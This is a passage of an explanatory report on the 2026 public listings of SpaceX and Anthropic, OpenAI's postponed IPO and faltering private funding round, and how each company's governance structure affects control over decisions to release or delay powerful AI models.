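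In October, OpenAI was hurrying to finish a private funding round before Anthropic listed, according to a Reuters report relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*. One reason was reportedly to keep investors from comparing its figures with Anthropic's disclosures. Anthropic published its prospectus before OpenAI had finished the round.

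OpenAI's own forecasts suggest that its accounts will look better in 2027. It has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). The same article cites a report in The Information that cash burn could be $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. On those figures, cash burn would fall from $1.29 per dollar of revenue in 2026 to 38 cents in 2027, but that depends on revenue tripling.

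### How OpenAI can afford to wait

Friar told staff that the $122 billion raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility on timing, and called an IPO "another fundraise". The forecasts reported in December support her:

- Cash burn in 2026 and 2027: $45 billion + $40 billion = $85 billion.
- March funding round: $122 billion.
- Left at the end of 2027: $122 billion − $85 billion = $37 billion.

This leaves out any cash OpenAI had before March and any it has raised since. It also assumes that investors will pay the full $122 billion they committed, some of which OpenAI may not have received yet.

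The money would not last long after that. When OpenAI filed in June, The Paypers reported that the company projected it would burn $85 billion in cash in 2028, even if sales doubled that year. A listing in the first half of 2027 would raise money before those larger costs come due.

Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, was less confident about OpenAI's alternatives to listing. When the company filed, he said it "doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for the enormous capital it needs (*‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI's next private funding round gave his warning some support.

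### The round that fell short

Investors started the talks in September with their $1.2 trillion offer, according to the Financial Times. OpenAI thought it deserved more because of demand for its Codex coding tool and its latest models. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the extra money could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters. It could also pay for acquisitions.

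| Reported | Amount sought | Valuation | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Not decided | $1.2 trillion offered, at least $1.5 trillion wanted | Early talks |
| 20 October | About $30 billion | More than $1.4 trillion | SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX in talks to join |
| 31 October | $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | About $11 billion raised |
| 1 December | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Still incomplete, deadline extended |

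OpenAI therefore cut the amount by a third and the valuation by about 11%. Bloomberg reported on 6 November that investors had already transferred the $11 billion. OpenAI is forecast to burn about $10 billion a quarter in 2027, so the $11 billion would pay for roughly one quarter's delay and the full $20 billion would pay for two.

Some reports overstated the proposed increase in valuation by describing $1.5 trillion as roughly double OpenAI's last private valuation of $730 billion. The $730 billion is the pre-money valuation, which excludes the $122 billion investors put in during the March round. Including that money gives a post-money valuation of $852 billion. A valuation of $1.5 trillion would have been 76% higher than that, and the reduced target of $1.25 trillion is 47% higher.

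OpenAI has not found enough buyers for even $20 billion of shares, or 1.6% of the company, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That valuation is 47% higher than eight months earlier and slightly above what investors first offered. If OpenAI sold 5% of its shares in an IPO, as SpaceX did, it would need buyers for $62.5 billion of shares at the same valuation.

OpenAI raised only $11 billion of the $30 billion it sought in its latest funding round, according to Коммерсантъ's *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд в последнем раунде* (2026), a Russian account of a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal attributed the weak demand to cooling interest in AI and a sell-off in technology shares after disappointing results from Google, Amazon and Intel. OpenAI planned to seek the rest from wealthy individuals and family offices, which manage rich families' money.

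A month later, investors were also complaining about OpenAI's opaque finances and how fast it was using cash, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). An adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that none of their clients was interested. That is only one adviser's experience, but OpenAI had hoped wealthy investors would complete the round.

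Altman sounded more optimistic on 16 November, at an event held by the news outlet Semafor. He said that AI revenue and demand were rising strongly (EconoTimes, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Cites AI Demand as Nvidia Prepares Results*, 2026). He also said that many hardware suppliers were basing their plans on the same few buyers (Duprey, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*, 2026). AI shares were falling at the time, and Nvidia's had lost 29% in a month.

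Even if Altman was right about demand for AI, that would not necessarily help his funding round. Customers were buying more from OpenAI, but investors had to decide whether the company was worth $1.25 trillion when shares in listed AI companies were cheaper than a month before.

### What waiting costs and saves

The lower OpenAI's valuation at listing, the larger the stake it must sell to raise the same amount. Suppose it wants to raise $60 billion by selling new shares. The percentages below are based on valuations that include the new money.

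| Valuation at the IPO | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|
| $800 billion | 7.5% |
| $1 trillion | 6.0% |
| $1.25 trillion | 4.8% |

If OpenAI could have listed at $1 trillion in 2026 and instead lists at $1.25 trillion in 2027, existing shareholders will keep an extra 1.2% of the company, worth $15 billion, because it waited. If it lists at $800 billion, they will give up an extra 1.5%.

Altman has been less concerned about the share price after the listing. If the shares drop, "then it falls", he told Vanity Fair, as quoted in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026). This is consistent with holding out for a high offer price, because OpenAI would keep the money it raised even if the shares later fell. A fall would matter more to employees, whom OpenAI pays partly in stock, and to investors who bought at the offer price.

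By staying private, OpenAI also keeps its accounts from competitors and avoids reporting to public shareholders every quarter. Investors in the private round have objected to this secrecy. The confusion over OpenAI's annualized revenue gave them particular reason to want audited figures. In April, Friar had described listing as a "credentializing moment" because outsiders would check the balance sheet and the SEC would oversee the company.

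OpenAI's employees and earlier investors have to wait to sell their shares on an exchange. Friar told staff in August not to worry if Anthropic listed first, saying, "We are running our own race." Anthropic has since listed, so its employees own shares with a public price and can sell them once their lock-ups end. This could make it harder for OpenAI to keep employees whom Anthropic also wants, although there is no good evidence yet that anyone has left because of the delay.

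Shares in the Japanese investment group SoftBank fell by as much as 13% after the June reports. SoftBank expected to have about $65 billion in OpenAI by October, and its shareholders had bet on an early listing. Shares in Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs slipped too, because a delayed IPO delays their fees. Despite the delay, SoftBank was in talks to put more money into OpenAI in October.

Waiting could also make borrowing more expensive for OpenAI. Radar Digital reported that the company may turn to the debt market to fund its operations and infrastructure, but the terms lenders would offer are not public. An IPO would normally help by giving lenders audited accounts to study. The cash from new shares would also give them more protection, because shareholders take losses first. SpaceX began selling $25 billion of bonds ten days after its shares started trading. OpenAI can borrow as a private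 company, but lenders tend to ask for higher interest or stricter conditions when they know less about a borrower's finances.

### Where the filing stands

As of 6 December, OpenAI had neither published its prospectus nor announced that it had withdrawn the draft. It had not given an offer price, a number of shares or an exact date.

To list, OpenAI would have to publish a prospectus with recent accounts at least 15 days before its road show. Companies can normally use accounts to the end of September for an IPO only until mid-February, after which the SEC requires audited results for all of 2026. Unless OpenAI moves quickly in the new year, its first public accounts will include the fourth quarter, and investors will be able to check whether it met its forecast of $35 billion in revenue for 2026.

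## Whether the companies competed for the same cash

The idea of a race between the three companies combines three claims: investors have a limited amount of money for new shares, the first company to list gains an advantage, and the company that raises the most capital will win in AI. Public investors do not seem to have been short of money. Raising it privately was harder, and OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion that way while Anthropic sold $93.5 billion of shares to the public. SpaceX listed first but gained little lasting advantage from it. In 2026, investors mostly put capital into companies that were already succeeding commercially.

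### Plenty of cash, or full portfolios

Optimists noted that US money market funds held almost $8 trillion, and that SpaceX's sale would take about 1% of it. Peter Hébert, co-founder of the venture capital firm Lux Capital, told the Financial Times that SpaceX's $75 billion would not be the year's largest raise of new capital, because OpenAI had already announced $122 billion from private investors.

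The $8 trillion in money market funds is a poor measure of demand for shares, however. People and companies keep money in these funds because they want safety or expect to need it soon, and few of them were waiting to buy shares in SpaceX.

Art Hogan of B. Riley Wealth disagreed, telling ION Analytics that "there is a finite amount of investment dollars". He warned that fund managers might have to sell other holdings to make room, and suggested spacing out the listings. Stock funds already keep nearly all their money in shares, and many pension funds have a target for how much they hold in shares. To buy SpaceX shares, these funds must sell something else or wait for new contributions.

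Both arguments can be right, because the effect on other shares depends on who buys. Suppose one fund has $20 in cash and owns all the shares in a small market, which are worth $80. It must keep 80% of its assets in shares. A company then sells $1 of new shares and spends the proceeds elsewhere.

- If savers buy the new shares with their own spare cash, the fund still has $80 of shares and $20 of cash. It has no reason to sell, and the existing shares keep their value.
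- If the fund buys the new shares, its cash falls to $19, which allows it only $76 of shares (80% of $95). It tries to sell, but nobody else is buying, so prices fall until its shares are worth $76. The new ones account for $1 of that, so the existing shares are worth $75, a loss of $5.

Real markets fall between these cases. Individuals may have used savings to buy SpaceX and Anthropic, but institutions were expected to get most of the shares.

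### A rough estimate

*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) argues that fixed rules like the one in the example make the whole stock market very sensitive to money moving in and out. It estimates that each $1 invested in the market raises its total value by about $5. The data cover the US from 1993 to 2018, according to Chicago Booth's *Why are financial markets so volatile*.

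Older theory holds that buying and selling have almost no effect on share prices, because investors would buy any share that became slightly cheap. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021) starts from how individual orders move prices and finds that $1 of buying raises a company's value by on the order of $1.

One can estimate how far new shares might push down the price of existing ones by dividing the value of the new shares by the value of the market, then multiplying by the price response. The Economist put the world's stock markets at about $130 trillion in December 2025. The US market was worth about $73 trillion in June, counting only shares that investors can freely trade.

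| New shares | Market | New shares as a percentage of the market | Fall with a response of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's main offering, $75 billion | World | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| SpaceX and Anthropic with over-allotment shares, $180 billion | World | 0.14% | 0.7% |
| SpaceX and Anthropic with over-allotment shares, $180 billion | US only | 0.25% | 1.2% |

With a response of one, the fall equals the percentage in the third column. The largest, 1.2%, is no more than the stock market loses on an ordinary bad day.

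A response of five may be too high for new issues. Gabaix and Koijen studied money moving into and out of the market, whereas a company that sells new shares spends the proceeds. Much of Anthropic's money will go to chipmakers and cloud companies, which should help their share prices. Investors also knew about both sales months ahead and could prepare. Some may have put new money into the stock market specifically to buy SpaceX or Anthropic shares.

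However, the estimate leaves out shares that come to market when lock-ups end. By late October, SpaceX's staged lock-up had released up to 3.9 billion shares, worth about $515 billion at the 4 December price, or six times as much as the company sold in June. If the holders had sold them all and kept the cash, the same method would give a 3.5% fall in US shares. They seem to have sold only a fraction, and some probably reinvested what they received.

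### Why similar shares could fall further

New shares should most reduce the prices of the shares they can replace. An investor in all three companies told the Financial Times that the public had spent years buying AI "in derivative ways", particularly through chipmakers such as Nvidia, and would buy shares in the AI labs directly as soon as it could. The investor expected the labs to sell their shares easily and the rest of the market to struggle. If the whole effect of SpaceX's main offering were concentrated in a tenth of the world market, share prices there would fall by about 3%, instead of 0.3% across the whole market.

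In *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?* (2009), Braun and Larrain tested this idea on 254 IPOs in 22 emerging markets between 1989 and 2002. For each IPO, they ranked up to 17 local industries by how closely their shares normally moved with those of the new company's industry. They measured this with US share prices so that family or business ties between local companies would not distort the ranking.

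In the month of the IPO, the industries most similar to the newly listed company did 0.51% worse than their local market, while the least similar did 0.15% better. This gap of 0.66 percentage points had not reversed a month later. The effect was statistically significant only for the largest third of IPOs, and Braun and Larrain found no effect in developed markets.

Braun and Larrain gave size as one reason. The average IPO in their emerging-market sample raised only $98 million, but that was 0.25% of the local stock market's value. Google's IPO was 0.01% of the US market. They thought no single IPO could move a market as deep as the American one, but that a wave of them might. SpaceX and Anthropic together sold shares worth about 0.25% of the US market, the same proportion as the average IPO in the sample. Still, the effect should be weaker in the US, because investors from around the world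 buy American shares, and they found the strongest effects in markets largely closed to foreigners.

China provides another test because its regulators have sometimes suspended all new listings. Research described by VoxChina examined share returns in Shanghai and Shenzhen around three suspensions and concluded that IPOs hurt companies already listed, partly by adding a competitor and partly by giving investors a close substitute for existing shares. Weaker companies were more vulnerable.

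### Did the sales push out other companies?

Technology shares fell before both 2026 listings, but the falls were far too large to have been caused mainly by funds selling to make room for the new shares. In one November session, the sell-off in AI shares removed nearly $2.5 trillion from the Nasdaq's value. Even if each dollar of selling lowered the market's value by five dollars, Anthropic's whole $93.5 billion sale would account for less than $470 billion. Investors had other reasons to sell, including the midterm elections and uncertainty about Nvidia's leadership.

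Anthropic's shares gained more than 45% between 25 November and 3 December. SpaceX's rose by about 4% between 25 November and 4 December, even though they were the obvious shares to sell to raise cash for Anthropic's.

By Anthropic's debut, US listings had raised $222.6 billion in 2026, 43% more than the 2021 record of $156 billion. Nasdaq's 64 IPOs raised $201.8 billion and the New York Stock Exchange's 42 raised $20.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq’s 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026). Anthropic's over-allotment shares, which closed the day after its debut, would take the total to about $235 billion.

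The record depends entirely on SpaceX and Anthropic, whose main offerings raised $156.3 billion, almost exactly as much as all US IPOs in 2021 combined. The other 104 companies raised at most $66 billion in total. This could mean that SpaceX and Anthropic took money that smaller companies would otherwise have received.

Official figures for the first half of 2026 suggest that the companies did not compete for the same cash. The SEC (2026) counted 208 IPOs that raised more than $137 billion, compared with 180 that raised $27 billion a year earlier. SpaceX raised $86 billion of the 2026 total, and the others raised about $51 billion, nearly twice the 2025 figure. Companies already listed also raised more by selling new shares, $111 billion compared with $84 billion. SpaceX listed only in mid-June, so most of these sales came before its own. But investors had known since 1 April that its listing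 was coming, and they do not seem to have saved their money for it.

The SEC evidently counts more offerings than the analysis EconoTimes cited, so subtracting one total from the other would not give a reliable figure for the second half. Worldwide, 836 listings had raised $227.3 billion by early October, the most since 2021, according to the accounting firm PwC in Investment Week's *Global IPO proceeds hit five-year high with 836 listings* (2026). SpaceX raised at least a third of that.

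### The smaller private market

Private money is scarcer than money in the stock market. The Economist reported that the assets managed by private investment firms grew by 10% a year from 2012 to 2021 but have since stopped growing, at just over $20 trillion. The pension funds and other institutions that supply this money want some of it back before they commit more. OpenAI's $122 billion round in March equaled about 0.6% of those assets, while SpaceX's main offering equaled 0.06% of the value of the world's listed shares. OpenAI also raised money from technology companies and other investors outside these firms, but it still needed large sums from a small number of backers.

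OpenAI's autumn funding round is the best evidence that the companies competed for cash. Wealthy investors who declined to buy OpenAI shares could soon buy Anthropic's on an exchange, where they could see published accounts and sell at any time. OpenAI reportedly hurried to finish its round before Anthropic listed, apparently because it feared losing investors to Anthropic.

The dates weaken the case a little that the companies competed for the same cash. OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion by 31 October, before Anthropic had sold any shares to the public. Anthropic had published its prospectus five days earlier, which gave investors a reason to hold money back, but those who turned OpenAI down complained about its opaque finances and heavy spending. Some may have preferred Anthropic, but investors can choose one company over another even when they have plenty of cash.

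### The case for going first

Hogan expected whichever company listed first to "capture most of the buzz". Bankers told ION Analytics that the first company focused purely on AI would also set the benchmark for the others. Investors would learn to judge AI companies by the measures that suited the first one, so a later company with a different business might look worse. SpaceX could not easily set that benchmark because it also had rockets and satellites, leaving Anthropic to set it.

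Another possible advantage has little to do with investors' cash. Chemmanur and He (2008) argued in *IPO Waves, Product Market Competition, and the Going Public Decision*, a draft of a paper published in 2011, that a listed company can take customers from competitors that stay private. The listed company may look more credible to customers and suppliers, use tradable shares to attract better staff, and buy other companies with its stock.

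The model has two competing companies, one more productive than the other. Both know that a breakthrough may soon make their industry more productive, and each can list before or after finding out. Listing is expensive. If it brought in only money, neither company would list before finding out, and the less productive one would never list, because it already has enough cash. If listing also wins customers, each has a reason to list early, and even a company that needs no money may list to protect its market share.

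Chemmanur and He tested the model's predictions on 6,647 IPOs. Companies in the first quarter of a wave later earned 2.3 percentage points more on their assets than those in the last quarter, a large difference when the average was 5%. Companies that listed alongside eight others from their industry earned 1.1 points less than those that listed alongside one. But better companies may be ready to list sooner, so these figures do not prove that listing early made companies more profitable.

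Palm, for example, listed early and won 80% of the market for handheld computers. Handspring, founded by former Palm employees, took most of the rest. Smartphones later replaced these devices, and neither company survived as an independent business.

Companies respond to their rivals' listings. *Are Companies More Likely to Go Public If Their Competitors Do?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a study by Cyrus Aghamolla and Richard Thakor of private drug developers, whose competitors can be identified exactly from their research projects. A developer was significantly more likely to list soon after a close rival had, even allowing for market conditions. The response was stronger among companies competing in research than among those already selling similar drugs.

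### The case for waiting

Investors have to spend time and money working out what an unfamiliar business is worth, and the first company to list compensates them with a lower offer price. Its accounts and share price then help investors value its competitors, which benefit without sharing the cost. If every company waits for another to go first, none will list. *Information Externalities and the Role of Underwriters in Primary Equity Markets* (Benveniste, Busaba and Wilhelm, 2002) examines how banks can deal with this problem. A bank that handles several similar IPOs can spread the cost of the first valuation across them.

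This theory also predicts waves of listings, because the first sale makes the next one easier. In Chemmanur and He's model, companies follow others into listing because they fear losing customers.

Listed companies may suffer when a competitor goes public. Hsu, Reed and Rocholl (2010) found that rivals' performance deteriorated substantially after an IPO. Spiegel and Tookes pointed out that the new listing need not be the cause, because a change in the whole industry could prompt one company to list and also hurt the others.

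### How the order worked out in 2026

| Company | Timing | Money raised | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | June 2026 | $75.0 billion in its main offering | Shares 2% below the offer price on 4 December |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | $81.3 billion in its main offering | Shares 46% above the offer price on 3 December |
| OpenAI | Expected in the first half of 2027 | About $11 billion of the $20 billion it sought privately in the autumn | Private round still incomplete on 1 December |

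Anthropic sold more stock than SpaceX, above its proposed price range and in a falling market, even though SpaceX went first. This suggests that SpaceX had not taken the best of a scarce supply of money. Waiting was not always an advantage, however, because OpenAI waited longest and did not have the easiest time.

Between June and November, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion to about $81 billion. It raised $91.6 billion in its IPO by selling 6.1% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At the $965 billion valuation that private investors accepted in May, it would have had to sell 9.5% to raise the same amount. For a company growing that quickly, waiting five months was probably worth more than any publicity from going first.

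SpaceX had reportedly bargained for early entry to the Nasdaq-100, and Anthropic also benefited because it qualified under the same new rules. But Anthropic does not seem to have underpriced its shares by much less than SpaceX did, although investors had SpaceX's listing to learn from. Anthropic's first-day return was 17%, compared with SpaceX's 19%.

Within days of listing, SpaceX agreed to buy the maker of Cursor for $60 billion in shares that the sellers could value on an exchange. The purchase took SpaceX into AI coding tools, where Anthropic and OpenAI were already strong. This was SpaceX's clearest gain from listing first, and it was the kind Chemmanur and He described.

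OpenAI did not follow the drug developers' pattern. It announced its confidential filing a week after Anthropic announced its own, then postponed its listing while its two rivals went ahead with theirs. Filing a draft costs little and does not commit a company to listing, so the two announcements are weak evidence that the companies were rushing to go public.

A benchmark can also hurt the companies that follow. Kelvin Wong, an analyst at the trading firm OANDA, warned in Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) that a lasting fall in Anthropic's shares could make investors reconsider what other AI companies are worth. SpaceX's experience suggests that the connection is weak. Its shares lost almost half their value between June and the end of July, yet in September private investors offered to invest in OpenAI at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, 41%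 more than in March.

So far, Anthropic's benchmark looks helpful to OpenAI. Anthropic's offer price valued it at 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion target implies about the same ratio if both companies count revenue by Anthropic's method. By 3 December, Anthropic's ratio had risen to 32, which would value OpenAI at $1.8 trillion. Investors may well pay less for OpenAI because its losses are much larger, but OpenAI can watch Anthropic's price for months before it has to set its own.

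### Does the best-funded company win?

The Week suggested that investors' cash could determine the winner of the AI era. OpenAI has made a similar argument to investors. According to the Financial Times, part of its pitch is that it will be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined point at which AI surpasses human ability, and that the rewards will far exceed its spending. If so, even a slight lead could be worth almost any amount of money.

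In December 2025, The Economist reported that OpenAI expected to use up another $115 billion before turning a profit in 2030. By May 2026, the Financial Times put the figure at about $600 billion. An AI company needs at least enough capital to pay for compute, without which it cannot train new models or serve its customers.

Above that minimum, having more money has not guaranteed success. At the end of 2025, private investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion and Anthropic at roughly $180 billion. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Both companies raised enormous sums that year:

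| Company | Main sums raised in 2026 | AI revenue, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $183 billion | $17.0 billion |
| OpenAI | $133 billion | About $10 billion |
| SpaceX | $111 billion, including $25 billion of bonds | $7.6 billion |

The companies rank in the same order by money raised and by AI revenue, but they earned much of the revenue before they raised the money. Anthropic received $118 billion of its total in November, after the quarter ended. Investors gave it the money because customers were already buying Claude.

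Revenue is also an imperfect measure of whose models are best, since it depends on prices, sales staff and available computing power as well. Hogan compared the contest to a horse race in which the lead changes every lap, with Google's Gemini ahead one month, then Claude, then OpenAI. The three companies also compete with Google, which can pay for much of its AI work from the profits of its existing businesses.

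SpaceX's AI business is the clearest example of how a company can have plenty of capital without having the best models. PitchBook's analyst thought xAI was losing the race to build the best models, even as its parent company prepared a record share sale. SpaceX had the money to build some of the world's largest data centers, and it now rents much of that computing power to Anthropic. If Anthropic is SpaceX's largest customer, as Bloomberg has reported, its rent made up about two thirds of SpaceX's third-quarter AI revenue.

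## Who controls the companies, and what listing does to safety commitments

People who buy shares in SpaceX or Anthropic own part of the company but cannot choose its leaders. Musk has about 82% of the votes at SpaceX. At Anthropic, a trust and the seven founders between them elect the whole board. OpenAI has not published its share terms, but a nonprofit foundation currently appoints all its directors. If the foundation keeps that power, public shareholders will not elect any directors.

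Shareholders therefore cannot vote down a safety decision at SpaceX or Anthropic. They can still sell their shares, and the people in control own a lot of the same stock.

### SpaceX: ten votes a share

The Class A shares that SpaceX sold to the public carry one vote each, while the Class B shares held by Musk and a small group of insiders carry ten. A Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an outsider.

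Musk owns about 42% of the stock. Suppose SpaceX had only 100 shares. Musk has 42 of them, all with ten votes, and other insiders have four more. (Four is the number that reproduces the reported 82%.)

- Musk: 42 × 10 = 420 votes.
- Other insiders: 4 × 10 = 40 votes.
- Everyone else: 54 × 1 = 54 votes.
- Musk's percentage: 420 ÷ 514 = 82%.

Fortune (2026) put Musk's control of SpaceX at 79% in May. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) gives a figure of nearly 85%. The higher figure may include 1.3 billion shares that he can already vote but will keep only if he leads the settlement of a million people on Mars.

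Only a shareholder vote can remove Musk as chief executive, chief technology officer or chairman, and he has enough votes to block his removal, according to National Law Review. The California pension fund CalPERS and two New York officials objected to about half a dozen such rules before SpaceX published its prospectus. Fortune found that the prospectus included all of them. Large investors called Musk's control "extreme" and "catastrophic", according to Morningstar's *SpaceX Misses the Spot for Governance-Focused Investors*.

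In *Top IPO, Weak Governance*, the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel expect the problem to grow. They warn that Musk could sell much of his stock and stay in charge, becoming what they call a small-minority controller. In the 100-share example, he could sell 29 of his 42 shares, about 70%, and still have a narrow majority of the votes.

His incentives would change as he sold shares. Suppose a project would cost SpaceX $100 and bring him a private benefit worth $30. With 42% of the stock, he would bear $42 of the cost and lose $12 overall. If his stake fell to 13%, he would bear only $13 and gain $17, while other shareholders bore the remaining $87.

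Another concern is how much time Musk will give SpaceX. The company has committed to keeping him as chief executive and chair but has set no limit on the time he spends elsewhere, according to ProMarket. Tesla also set no limit, and he was away for months while he bought Twitter and then ran the government's cost-cutting office.

Shareholders have often done well under founder control, at least at first. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Jay Ritter's data on technology IPOs since 1980. Companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But three years of returns cannot test Bebchuk and Kastiel's main objection, which is to control that never ends. They argued in 2017 that a founder's special knowledge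 loses value over time, while the harm from being unable to replace him grows. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, wants unequal voting rights to expire seven to 15 years after an IPO, but SpaceX's have no expiry date.

### Anthropic: a trust and a founders' share

Anthropic has five classes of stock, which separate votes from money more sharply than SpaceX's two.

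| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
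| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most questions put to shareholders. A single share gives the founders enough votes to win it, and Anthropic cannot dilute that share's voting power by issuing more stock. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Their total of roughly 1.7 billion is more than the public bought in the IPO. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

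Public shareholders could have a real say if the founders disagreed. Lichtenberg reports that when a majority of the founders cannot agree, the votes attached to their share are split in proportion to the Class A votes. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. New shareholders would need at least two annual elections to replace most directors.

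*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, excluding the over-allotment shares. Neither has a general vote, but both have influence through their contracts to supply Anthropic with compute and financing. Zinner cautions that having contractual rights does not show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

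### What the trust can and cannot do

Anthropic created the trust to keep the board from answering only to investors. Anthropic says the trustees own none of its stock and take no share of its profits. They choose their own successors by majority vote and can serve any number of one-year terms.

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic published its final prospectus. The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them became known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance but not to judging the dangers of AI.

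In October, four days before the prospectus came out, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) said the trust could block important company decisions under undisclosed rules. The prospectus describes narrower powers. Anthropic states in it that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can give advice and replace directors.

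The trust's majority on the board is also less secure than four seats out of seven suggests. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had filled only three of its four seats in early October, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie between its three directors and the other three. One of the four seats also requires additional approval, Zinner reports, so the trust may not be able to fill it alone.

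The founders also have some connection to the choice of trustees, because the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on nominating committees, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board.

### Changing the trust's powers

Anthropic's pre-IPO charter required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes to turn the trust's share into ordinary stock. But when Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it allowed large enough majorities of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check all the conditions.

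In June, before Anthropic revealed the founders' share, Gioino (2026) relayed a warning in *Harvard Law* that the company was about to sell "a safety mission Wall Street can veto". Such a veto now looks unlikely, since public investors cannot win even an ordinary vote if the founders vote together. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

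Unlike the trustees, the people who could overrule them have a financial interest in releasing a profitable model, because the founders and employees own so much stock.

### OpenAI: a foundation above the company

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this power in an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it reorganized as a public benefit corporation. A 26% owner could not normally choose a whole board, so the foundation's power comes from special rights. Selling shares in an IPO would therefore reduce the foundation's stake without necessarily weakening its control.

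The agreement also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that these protections were stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But she worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation also has a financial interest, since its stake would be worth about $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking.

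OpenAI has tried to keep some of its foundation's directors separate from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

### One decision in three companies

Suppose each company has finished a profitable new model, and someone wants to delay it because tests suggest it could be dangerous.

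| | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order the delay | Musk | Management or the board | Altman, the board or the safety committee |
| Who could overrule it | In practice, only Musk | The board, if management ordered it | The board, if Altman ordered it; the foundation, if its committee did |
| Who could sue | Shareholders, in arbitration and without class actions | Shareholders with $2 million of stock | Holders of 2% of the stock, until OpenAI lists |

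At SpaceX, the outcome depends on Musk, because he controls the election of the board that is formally above him. He could delay the model for as long as he liked, whatever other shareholders thought, or release it over everyone's objections.

At Anthropic, Amodei could delay the model himself, and public shareholders could not vote to reverse his decision. If he wanted to release it and the trustees disagreed, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the model may be out before the board acts. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Kevin Frazier, who runs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen an explicit rule in the prospectus that decisions to release or delay a model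 must go to the board.

OpenAI's rules address the case most directly and, on paper, provide the strongest check among the three companies. An internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release the model, and the foundation's committee can stop the release.

OpenAI's history is the main reason to doubt that this brake would work. In November 2023, its board used an undisputed legal power to fire Altman. After a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he returned within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a safety dispute. Even so, the episode showed that directors can struggle to use their powers when employees are willing to leave. A safety committee that halted an important model might face the same resistance.

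### Who can sue

As public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI have a balancing duty that also covers the interests of people their conduct affects. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

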